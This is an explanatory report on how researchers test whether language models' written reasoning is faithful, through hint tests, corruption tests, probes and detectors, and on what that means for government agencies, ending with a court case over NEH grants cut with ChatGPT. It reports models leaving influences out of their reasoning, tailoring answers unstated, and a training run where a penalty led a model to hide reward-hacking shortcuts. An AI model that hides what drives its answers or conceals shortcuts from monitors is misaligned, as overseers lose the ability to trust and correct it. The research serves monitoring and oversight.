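Researchers can test whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful by asking the model the same question twice with one thing changed. In the most common experiment, the hint test, they add a hint to the prompt and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning.

### How a hint test works

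Du and colleagues ran a small hint test on everyday moral judgments. The model reads a post about a dispute and has to decide whether the author is in the wrong. Suppose the author sold a flatmate's bicycle without asking. The test then has four steps:

1. The researcher asks the question without a cue. The model answers that the author is in the wrong.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a sentence which says that an expert thinks the author is not in the wrong. The model now agrees with the expert.
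3. The researcher keeps the case because the answer moved to the one the cue suggested. If the answer had stayed the same, the researcher would drop the case, since there would be no sign that the cue had any effect.
4. The researcher checks the reasoning from the second run. It passes if it mentions the expert's view. It fails if it gives only some other reason, such as that the flatmate never rode the bicycle.

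The result is a rate:

acknowledgment rate = cases where the reasoning mentions the cue / cases where the answer moved to the cue

If the cue changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions the cue in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%.

The researcher doesn't need access to the model's parameters. The two prompts differ only in the cue, so a consistent change in the answer must come from the cue. But the model's output is partly random, so a single answer can also change by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI handles this in similar tests, by running each question 30 times with the added material and 30 times without. Suppose a model gives the cued answer 6 times without the cue and 24 times with it. The cue has raised the frequency from 20% to 80%, but about 6 of the 24 answers would probably have come up anyway.

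Even when the added material has no effect, about half of the questions will seem to show one by chance. OpenAI therefore uses some runs to select the questions with a clear effect and the remaining runs to measure it. Before it did this, one of its tests had wrongly suggested that a model's reasoning became less informative late in training.

### From the first tests to twelve open-weight models

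*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models difficult reasoning tasks with misleading features, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their written reasoning.

Chen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, applied the test to models trained to write long chains of thought, using six kinds of cue on multiple-choice exam questions. When a cue changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Reasoning that left out the cue also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not evidence of completeness. Both models date from early 2025, and their developers have since released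 much stronger ones.

Young repeated the experiment in March 2026 on 12 models from nine families, including DeepSeek's and OpenAI's. All 12 were open-weight, meaning the developer has published the model's parameters. Of the 498 questions, 300 covered 57 academic subjects and 198 were graduate-level science questions. For each question, Young picked one of the three wrong answers at random and made all six cues point to it. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each cue, for a total of 41,832 runs.

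One cue moved the chosen wrong answer to position A. It changed few answers, and Young left it out of the main scoring because there was no added text for the reasoning to mention. The other five cues changed the answer in about a third of the runs, or 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the cue in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%.

The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably better, and two models with 32 billion parameters each scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young concludes that training matters more than size, which is plausible, but the 12 models differ in too many ways to show which part of the training is responsible.

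The rate also depended on the cue. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's scores and those from a second scoring method.

| Cue | What the prompt told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous answer | It chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert | A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
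| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list C as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading | The automatic grader expects C | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Leaked key | A stolen answer key gives C | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude Sonnet 4's count, models mentioned the previous answer and the expert least often, and cues that involved breaking rules most often. Young had expected them to mention subtle cues least often. One explanation Young suggests for the result is that developers train models to flag unethical behaviour, but the experiment did not test this.

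An agency's files are full of earlier decisions and expert opinions but are unlikely to contain stolen answer keys. The cues that models mentioned least often are therefore the ones most like the material an agency would give a model.

### How much the rate depends on the scorer

The second scoring method produced a rate of 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases, 12.9 percentage points higher. It first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. If there was no match, three language models voted on whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Claude Sonnet 4 applied that stricter test in every case.

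Suppose the reasoning mentions that a professor favours C, then works through the problem and settles on C. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a judge who asks whether the reasoning relied on the professor may decide that it did not. Such cases probably explain most of the 43-point gap between the two methods on the expert cue. Young reports that agreement between scorers on that cue was barely better than chance.

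The relative rankings change with the counting method, although Young says they are stable. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh of the 12 models by Claude Sonnet 4's count and first by the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. The expert cue has the second-lowest rate by one count and the highest by the other. The previous-answer cue, however, stays near the bottom in both.

Young compared the scorers with each other but not with judgments by human readers, so it is unclear which is more accurate. Other researchers use looser criteria. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), for example, the scorer looks for "any reference to a professor, academic authority, or Stanford affiliation". The choice of criterion also affects comparisons between studies. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues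 found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

The stricter criterion is more useful to an agency. If a model's reasoning mentions the chief engineer's opinion in passing and then gives the pollution readings as the basis for its finding, a company could still waste effort disputing the readings.

### The gap between the reasoning and the final answer

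These rates are for the chain of thought, but many users see only the final answer. Young therefore searched the chains of thought and the answers separately for words connected with each cue. On average across the 12 models, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the answers.

In Young (2026), *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a companion paper, the same kind of search covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the cue suggested. The cue words appeared in:

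- both texts in 32.4% of cases;
- only the chain of thought in 55.4%;
- only the answer in 0.5%; and
- neither text in 11.8%.

Someone who saw only the answer would thus have found no trace of the cue in about two thirds of the cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who also saw the chain of thought. The difference was especially large for OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B. Its chain of thought contained the cue words in 93% of 819 cases, but its answer never did. By contrast, Qwen3.5-27B's answers contained them about 80% of the time.

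The word search is crude because it counts words such as "evaluation" and "consistent", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to the cue. A long chain of thought is more likely than a short answer to contain such words by chance. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but accidental matches are unlikely to explain a difference as large as GPT-OSS-120B's.

Young's description of the models as suppressing what they know goes further than the evidence. The prompts told them to select one answer, so a reply may leave out the professor simply because it is short. Young also suggests a less sinister cause, that developers often reward models only for correct answers, so nothing in the training encourages them to mention a cue in the final text.

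Whatever its cause, the omission matters to an agency because a service that returns only answers leaves the agency without the chain of thought to put in the administrative record. Young's models exposed their whole chain of thought, so the counts do not show how much of it would remain in a summary like the one OpenAI gave users of o1.

### Exam questions and regulatory judgments

An exam question has one right answer, and in most of these experiments the cue points to a wrong one. An agency seldom has a known right answer to check the model against, and its files may contain opinions that it should consider, such as an engineer's view of a faulty monitor. A model that follows such an opinion may be reasoning well, but the people affected need to know that it did so that they can dispute the opinion.

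There is some evidence that models mention helpful hints less often than misleading ones. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, and that its reasoning mentioned 94.6% of the misleading hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The study covered only one model and one type of puzzle. If the pattern holds more widely, tests with misleading hints overstate how complete a model's written reasoning would be in an agency where most of the advice it receives is sound.

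A hint test also detects only the influence that the researcher planted. A model's reasoning may mention the hint but leave out something else that affected the answer, such as the order of the documents, so a high score is weak evidence that the model would mention influences nobody tested. The test does not show whether the written steps produced the answer, either. Other researchers test that by altering the steps.

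Models also omit influences on their answers when researchers haven't planted an artificial cue. Young cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that models' reasoning was frequently unfaithful with ordinary prompts.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that complete faithfulness is the wrong goal, because it is too strict and may be impossible to measure. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a reader who knows this can still follow the working. They instead measure whether someone reading the reasoning can predict the behaviour that matters. Courts similarly uphold an incomplete explanation when they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. But on this argument, a gap is acceptable only if the reader can fill it. If a model follows an engineer's remark but its reasoning discusses only pollution readings, the reader cannot tell that the remark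 influenced the answer.

### Cues inside emails and other documents

A newer experiment is closer to office work. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models in August 2026 on questions about values. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. A cue reveals something about the user, such as whether they are liberal or conservative, and the researchers check whether the model tailors its answer to match.

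They placed the cue either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had apparently fetched, such as emails or notes. The cue either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from the raw documents. The wording was identical in the user's message and the fetched material, so any difference between those two conditions came from how the cue reached the model.

The scoring was stricter than in most hint tests, since the reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer. The researchers also calculated how often a model followed the preference without stating that decision:

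unstated tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half of the answers follow the user's preference, and the decision to follow it appears in the reasoning for 40% of those, then unstated tailoring occurs in 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6).

For all 15 models, the reasoning stated the decision to tailor the answer less often when the cue was in fetched material than when it was in the user's message. Unstated tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for fetched material, depending on the model. The reasoning also stated the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference. The clarity of the cues does not seem to explain this second result. The researchers had 11 of the models rate how clear each cue was, and most of the difference remained between cues with similar ratings.

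This is weaker evidence of influence than a changed exam answer, because each question had only two sides and some answers would have matched the user's preference by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. The comparison between the user's message and fetched material is more reliable, because chance matches should affect both.

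The researchers told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in unstated tailoring between fetched material and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because unstated tailoring rose for user messages. The instruction reduced unstated tailoring from fetched material for GLM 5.2 and two DeepSeek models. Because the results varied by model, an agency would have to test the instruction on its own model.

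The researchers also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. It scored a tailored response higher than an untailored one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the chain of thought improved this by only one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue was in fetched material. An official who reviewed a finding by reading the model's reasoning might therefore get little help in noticing that an email in the file had affected the result.

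### Training that changes what the reasoning mentions

A model's tendency to mention its influences can also change during training. Models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in an automatic test instead of solving the problem. Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to exploit hints more, the models' reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Developers could try to discourage shortcuts by penalising reasoning that discusses them, but a model may then learn to leave them out of its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of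 any production model. Terms connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty, rather than longer training alone, caused the change.

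OpenAI made a similar mistake with models it released to the public. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company's graders had seen the chain of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found "no clear reductions" in how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis and noted that Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake with its models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

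The effect of grading the reasoning therefore seems to depend on how strongly the grading rewards or punishes what the model writes there. An agency that buys a model cannot observe this. OpenAI itself discovered the problem only after it built a new automated system to look for it, when the models were already in use. To rely on a hint test, an agency would need to run it on the exact version it uses and repeat it whenever the developer changed the model.

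## Experiments that test whether the written steps produce the answer

To test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, researchers change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or they examine the model's internal activity to see how early the answer was determined.

Suppose a model writes that a plant's pollution readings average above the limit, and then concludes that the plant broke the limit. A researcher could delete the sentence about the readings, or reverse its meaning, and have the model continue from there. If the model still concludes that the plant broke the limit, the sentence probably did not produce that conclusion.

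### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the main tests of this kind. They had a model with 175 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions from eight collections, and gathered 100 chains of thought for each question. They then altered the chains in four ways:

1. They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
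2. They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
3. They had a language model reword the chain, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information.
4. They replaced the chain with dots, in case the model only needed the extra computing time.

In one question, 30% of an imaginary population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not an option, and picked 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the figure in its written reasoning.

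The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three collections of school science questions. Dots did not improve accuracy and rewording hardly affected it, so when the chain helped, it seems to have helped because of its content.

Lanham and colleagues call reasoning "post hoc" if the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. Unlike the post hoc rationalisations that courts reject, such reasoning can appear before the answer in the text.

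A chain of thought that influences the answer may still be unfaithful, because it can leave out other influences. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no independent way to know how the model reached its answers.

### Misleading results from these tests

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that a corruption test may only detect where the text states the answer. Worked solutions to maths problems often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia gave 300 worked solutions to a model with 3 billion parameters. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the line that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by just 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying that line. Larger models did this less. When the steps were correct but the final line was wrong, a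 model with 32 billion parameters followed the wrong line about 1% of the time.

*CRoS* (2026) points out that cutting a step removes information as well as reasoning. If that step contained the only statement of a calculated total, the answer may change simply because the total is missing.

The two kinds of test can also give conflicting results on the same task. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models whether statements about history contained anachronisms. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers, but replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half. The models mostly did not need their own reasoning, but they often followed bad reasoning when given it. An agency that ran only the test with misleading arguments could wrongly conclude that the model's own reasoning had produced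 its answers.

### The importance of a single step

Du and colleagues avoid these problems by leaving the text as the model wrote it. They stop the reasoning after each step, let the model continue from that point 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original final answer. The importance of a step is the change it makes to the probability of that answer:

importance of step t = P(original answer | prompt and steps 1 to t) − P(original answer | prompt and steps 1 to t − 1)

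If 20 of the 50 continuations that start just before a step reach the answer, and 45 of the 50 that start just after it do, the step's importance is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

In one competition geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks while checking its work. The first, about a possible error in the problem setup, did not change the probability of the final answer. The second, about a possible error in the coordinates of one point, led the model to a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

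With 50 continuations, an estimate near 50% is typically off by about 7 percentage points. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts over several steps. They called a step consequential only if they were at least 95% sure it had moved the probability by more than 10 points. In the chains they used for their main test of readers, about 2% of steps qualified.

A step with no importance may still be true and logically necessary. If a model can reach the same answer from any point, no single step will change that answer's probability much.

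Du and colleagues also applied their measure to the moral disputes from their hint test. At least one step was consequential in 58% of the responses without a cue, but in only 15% when the prompt included an expert's opinion. In one example with the cue, the model was almost certain from the start to give the answer it ended up giving, and nothing it wrote made a difference. Reasoning like this would pass a hint test if it mentioned the expert, even though the mention had no effect on the answer.

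The method takes a lot of computation. Models trained to reason at length write hundreds of steps, and a chain of 300 steps would need 15,000 continuations. An agency could test a sample of its decisions this way, but probably not all of them.

### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

An official who reviews a model's reasoning has only the text, so Du and colleagues tested whether language models could find the consequential steps by reading. Because the correct labels came from random samples, even a perfect reader could not get a perfect score, so the researchers estimated the best achievable score and compared the models' scores with it.

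The best reader without special training, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored about a ninth of the achievable maximum on one set of problems and a sixth on another. Training helped mostly with reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained readers reached roughly half the maximum, compared with 10 to 20% for reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to recognise than the steps that lead to a right answer. They also note that models often go wrong only when they state the final answer, which is an easy place to look.

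These tests used only maths problems and no human readers, and the models that wrote the reasoning had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) did collect people's judgements in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They altered models' parameters to make them forget individual steps, and found that people did not consider the steps this method identified as most relevant to be plausible. Neither study tested officials reading regulatory findings, but both count against assuming that an official could spot the influential steps.

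### Reading the answer before the model states it

If researchers have access to a model's internal calculations, they can train a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from them. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this for two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they compared three ways of predicting the final answer:

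- a probe read the model's internal activity;
- the researchers made the model answer immediately; and
- another language model read the text so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

On general exam questions, which mostly require recall, the first two methods were highly accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed an answer. For 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

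On graduate-level science questions, all three methods were about as accurate as guessing at first and improved as the reasoning went on. The text tracked the internal answer closely for DeepSeek-R1 and less closely for GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was more genuine on the harder questions.

They also found that DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked about half as often per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout as in other responses. A written change of mind is therefore some evidence that the model was really undecided. But they found no consistent pattern in whether the written change came before or after the internal one.

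Cox and colleagues applied probes even earlier, just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. They tested five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored about 0.99 or higher on anachronisms and on whether social behaviour was acceptable, 0.81 to 0.96 on whether sports statements were plausible, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning improved accuracy most on the logic questions, where the models seem to have worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

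A probe might succeed just because the question makes the answer easy to predict. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer. This often reversed their answers, and more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. Some models then invented facts to support the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player.

These results suggest that the internal signal helped to cause the answer, but a model sometimes changes its early leaning. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 began with the wrong answer to a programming question and corrected it after identifying a difference between two versions of the programming language. Cox and colleagues also tested a model trained for reasoning, and their pushes seldom changed its answers.

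The questions about social behaviour are closest to an agency's quick judgments, such as whether a comment is relevant to a proposed rule. If models reach such judgments as early as they reached their answers to Cox and colleagues' questions, the written reasons would mostly justify an answer the model had already reached.

### Internal activity as evidence in a record

An agency might want to file evidence that a model's explanation was faithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes VERITAS, a detector meant to supply such evidence. VERITAS feeds a question and the written reasoning through a model, translates the model's internal activity at each stage into related words, and checks whether the pattern resembles that of faithful or unfaithful examples.

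The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of faithful and unfaithful reasoning that the detector identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector averaged 0.74 to 0.75 over five collections of questions, depending on the model it used. Its scores on individual collections ranged from 0.62 on biomedical questions to 0.88 on another collection. Small language models given only the text averaged 0.50 to 0.58.

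Suppose an agency checks 1,000 findings, 200 of which have unfaithful explanations, and the detector classifies 75% of each kind correctly. It will catch 150 of the unfaithful explanations and miss 50. It will also flag 200 faithful ones, so most of its 350 warnings will be false. The warnings could help the agency choose which findings to recheck by hand, but they would be poor evidence about any one person's case.

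A more basic problem is that VERITAS usually examines a different model from the one that wrote the reasoning. It reads the internal activity of one of two small open-weight models as they process the text. An agency could therefore use it on reasoning from a model whose parameters the agency cannot see, but it would not be observing the calculation that produced the decision. The examples used to train the detector were also only indirect evidence of faithfulness. In one collection, reasoning counted as faithful if it acknowledged a planted hint, and in the others, experts had judged the reasoning. Wang and colleagues say that the detector's output is a diagnostic tool and not a "ground-truth" explanation.

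If an agency relied on the detector, it would be using a second model as evidence that the first could be trusted. A challenger could demand the detector's assumptions and error rates, and ask whether anyone had tested it on that kind of decision. Rerunning the original model with a changed reading or step would give better evidence, and others could repeat the test.

### The case for imperfect reasoning

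Some researchers think this kind of work sets too high a standard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accepts that readers cannot take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), it reports experiments suggesting that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor their models in practice. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint is not the same as being unfaithful, since a model's internal calculations may not convert neatly into a series of steps.

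*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that an unmentioned influence may tip the model's choices at individual steps while the written reasoning stays plausible. The article argues that such nudges could cause some harmful behaviour but would not let a model carry out a complex hidden scheme, so reading the reasoning remains useful for safety.

That is a good argument for a developer watching for elaborate misconduct, but it is less reassuring for an agency, because a single nudge can decide a borderline case. Still, imperfect reasoning can help an official find mistakes, though it is less useful for proving that there were none. If a model writes that it compared a daily reading with an annual limit, the official can check the comparison and correct it.

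### Tasks that a model cannot do without written steps

Written reasoning seems more dependable when the model needs it to get the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed their largest model's answer less often than it changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters. They suspected that larger models can often answer without the steps. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested what happens when a model cannot answer without them.

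Xin had models track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps. Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C, D, and the model has to swap the contents of boxes 1 and 2, then those of boxes 2 and 3. The correct arrangements are B, A, C, D and then B, C, A, D. Xin replaced one of the written arrangements with a wrong one, such as C, A, B, D after the first swap. A model that relies on its written steps will then answer C, B, A, D, while one that has worked out the answer internally can still answer B, C, A, D.

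With four or more swaps and no written steps, even the capable models did no better than guessing. When models could write the steps, larger ones relied on the steps more. In the Qwen3 family, models with 0.6 billion parameters followed the altered step 16 to 18% of the time, compared with 97 to 100% for those with 14 billion. Much of the difference arose because the smallest models could not track the boxes reliably. But the trend remained among capable models when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps were correct before the change.

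Some evidence seems to point the other way. Anthropic reported that in the hint tests by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning was on average less faithful on harder questions. But a hint lets a model skip the work, so a hard question with a hint may no longer require written steps. This argument therefore applies only to tasks that have no shortcut, not to all difficult tasks.

Some agency tasks probably meet that condition:

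- applying a long series of amendments to a permit to find the limit in force on a particular date;
- calculating a disability budget with many adjustments, as in Idaho; and
- adding up a plant's emissions from dozens of separate entries and comparing the total with its annual limit.

A model probably does not need written steps to make short judgments, such as whether a comment supports a proposed rule or whether a document concerns a certain subject. It may be able to make those before it writes anything.

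Whether a task requires written steps depends on the model. On problems with only two swaps, the smallest Qwen3 model that Xin tested solved 9% without written steps and the largest solved 58%. The leading models are much larger. An agency could check its own task by asking the model for answers alone on cases where the agency already knows the result. It would first have to remove from the file any recommendation that gives the answer away. If accuracy falls to the level of guessing, the model needs the steps.

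Many of the tasks that pass this check are calculations that ordinary software could do with a formula anyone can inspect. If an agency uses a language model instead, an official can check the working line by line, but the working may not explain the choices behind it. For example, a model could leave out two of a plant's emissions readings because the chief engineer called them unreliable, then add up the rest correctly. The total would depend on the written steps, but those steps might not mention the engineer.

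## The record of agencies' use of language models

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. For many of them, an official had first asked ChatGPT whether the project related to diversity. In the lawsuits that followed, the government had to hand over his prompts and ChatGPT's written reasons, which provide an unusually full record of how the government used a language model in a decision.

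### How officials chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, museum exhibitions and similar projects. Expert panels, staff and a council of 26 private citizens review applications before the chairperson decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, could recall only a couple of terminated grants in his roughly two decades there, and in those cases the recipient had broken the terms.

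In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a loose term for efforts to include groups that have faced exclusion or discrimination. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new White House body for cutting spending, met the leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Both men were in their twenties and had never worked in government or reviewed humanities projects.

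A federal trial judge in Manhattan, Colleen McMahon, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, set out what happened in an opinion of 7 May 2026. The selection had four main parts:

1. NEH staff rated the grants awarded since President Biden took office as high, medium, low or "not applicable", according to how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects.
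2. Fox searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and put the results in lists that he called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".
3. He used ChatGPT to look for links to DEI in grants that the staff had marked "not applicable".
4. He combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a spreadsheet of grants to cancel, which had a column headed "DEI Rationale".

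For each grant, Fox pasted a short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

The prompt's format limited what the explanations could show because it put the answer first and left room for only about 20 words. Unless the model version Fox used reasoned in hidden text before answering, its explanation could not have influenced its answer.

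One project was a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to change their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered yes, saying that the description showed "how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics". The answer included the tag "#DEI" and ran to nearly 180 characters, well over the limit. Another grant would have helped restore the oldest surviving Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York. ChatGPT linked it to DEI, saying that the project was "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" of that period.

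DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. McMahon found that 1,057 grants were cancelled solely because they had been identified as related to DEI.

### What the acting chairman knew

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received the spreadsheets, but no one told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel.

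Even so, McDonald could see from the text that some of the reasons were poor. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that several failed to support the label. In one, ChatGPT had described a library's plan to digitise old medical books with movable flaps as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterised the grant.

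Reading a model's reasons can therefore expose some bad decisions, even when the reader does not know where the reasons came from. McDonald's reading made no difference here because he had no real power to act on what he saw. In the same email he told Fox, "it's your decision", and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had both rejected McDonald's recommendation.

DOGE wrote the termination notices and sent them under McDonald's name from an address outside the NEH. One version told recipients that their grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and that the NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, or say anything about the particular project. A recipient who had only this notice could not have known that a one-sentence rationale existed, and so could not have disputed it.

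### The grounds of the decision

Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grant recipients sued. McMahon decided for them without a trial, on three grounds.

The first was free speech. The government may choose its own message, but McMahon held that NEH grants support private expression, and that officials may not withdraw that support because they dislike a viewpoint. She found that DOGE had done so by cancelling grants it associated with DEI, and that it had also penalised recipients for their perceived association with the Biden administration.

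The second was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified government discrimination. DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants. Courts demand a very strong justification for most such classifications, and McMahon found that DOGE's would fail even the most lenient test.

The third was that DOGE lacked statutory authority. Congress had given the power over NEH grants to the chairperson, but DOGE made the decisions.

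None of these grounds makes it unlawful for an agency to use a language model. Fox would have broken the same rules if he had sorted the grants by hand. McMahon also said it did not matter whether the DEI labels were correct, because the government had acted on a forbidden criterion either way.

The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious under the APA, but McMahon did not decide this claim because the plaintiffs could get the same relief on their other claims. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had indicated that at least some APA challenges to cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The Authors Guild conceded that those orders appeared to rule out its APA claims in McMahon's court, but kept the point open for appeal. It was also unsettled whether DOGE counts as an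 "agency" under the APA.

The case therefore does not establish whether an agency could satisfy the duty to explain with short reasons from a language model. McMahon criticised the reasons in this case, but her remarks are not a ruling on the APA. She wrote that many showed an "utter lack of reasoning", and that it was "simply impossible to know what to say" about a rationale for cancelling a medical humanities programme.

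### Whether the rationales showed why ChatGPT answered yes

For the equal protection claim, McMahon used ChatGPT's rationales as evidence of what had produced its answers. She wrote that in hundreds of cases the rationales made clear that ChatGPT had applied the DEI label solely because a project involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. One grant was for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black people after the Civil War. The reason ChatGPT gave was that the film explored an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights".

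The hint tests are a reason for caution about this inference, but the ruling did not depend on it. Fox testified that he agreed with the label because the film was "focused on a singular race", and he had searched for racial terms himself. His testimony and searches linked race to the cancellation, regardless of how ChatGPT produced the label.

Two projects for veterans give better evidence about ChatGPT. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. The other project was a programme on war literature for veterans and serving members of the military, with separate forums for people in West Texas. ChatGPT answered no, explaining that this project "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the only real difference was race.

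This resembles the experiments in which researchers change one thing in a prompt, though the two descriptions also differed in other ways. The first, for instance, mentioned recognising the veterans' contributions to America. A cleaner test would submit the first description many times with the words "Chinese American" and many times without them. Anyone with the prompt and the same version of the model could run this test cheaply.

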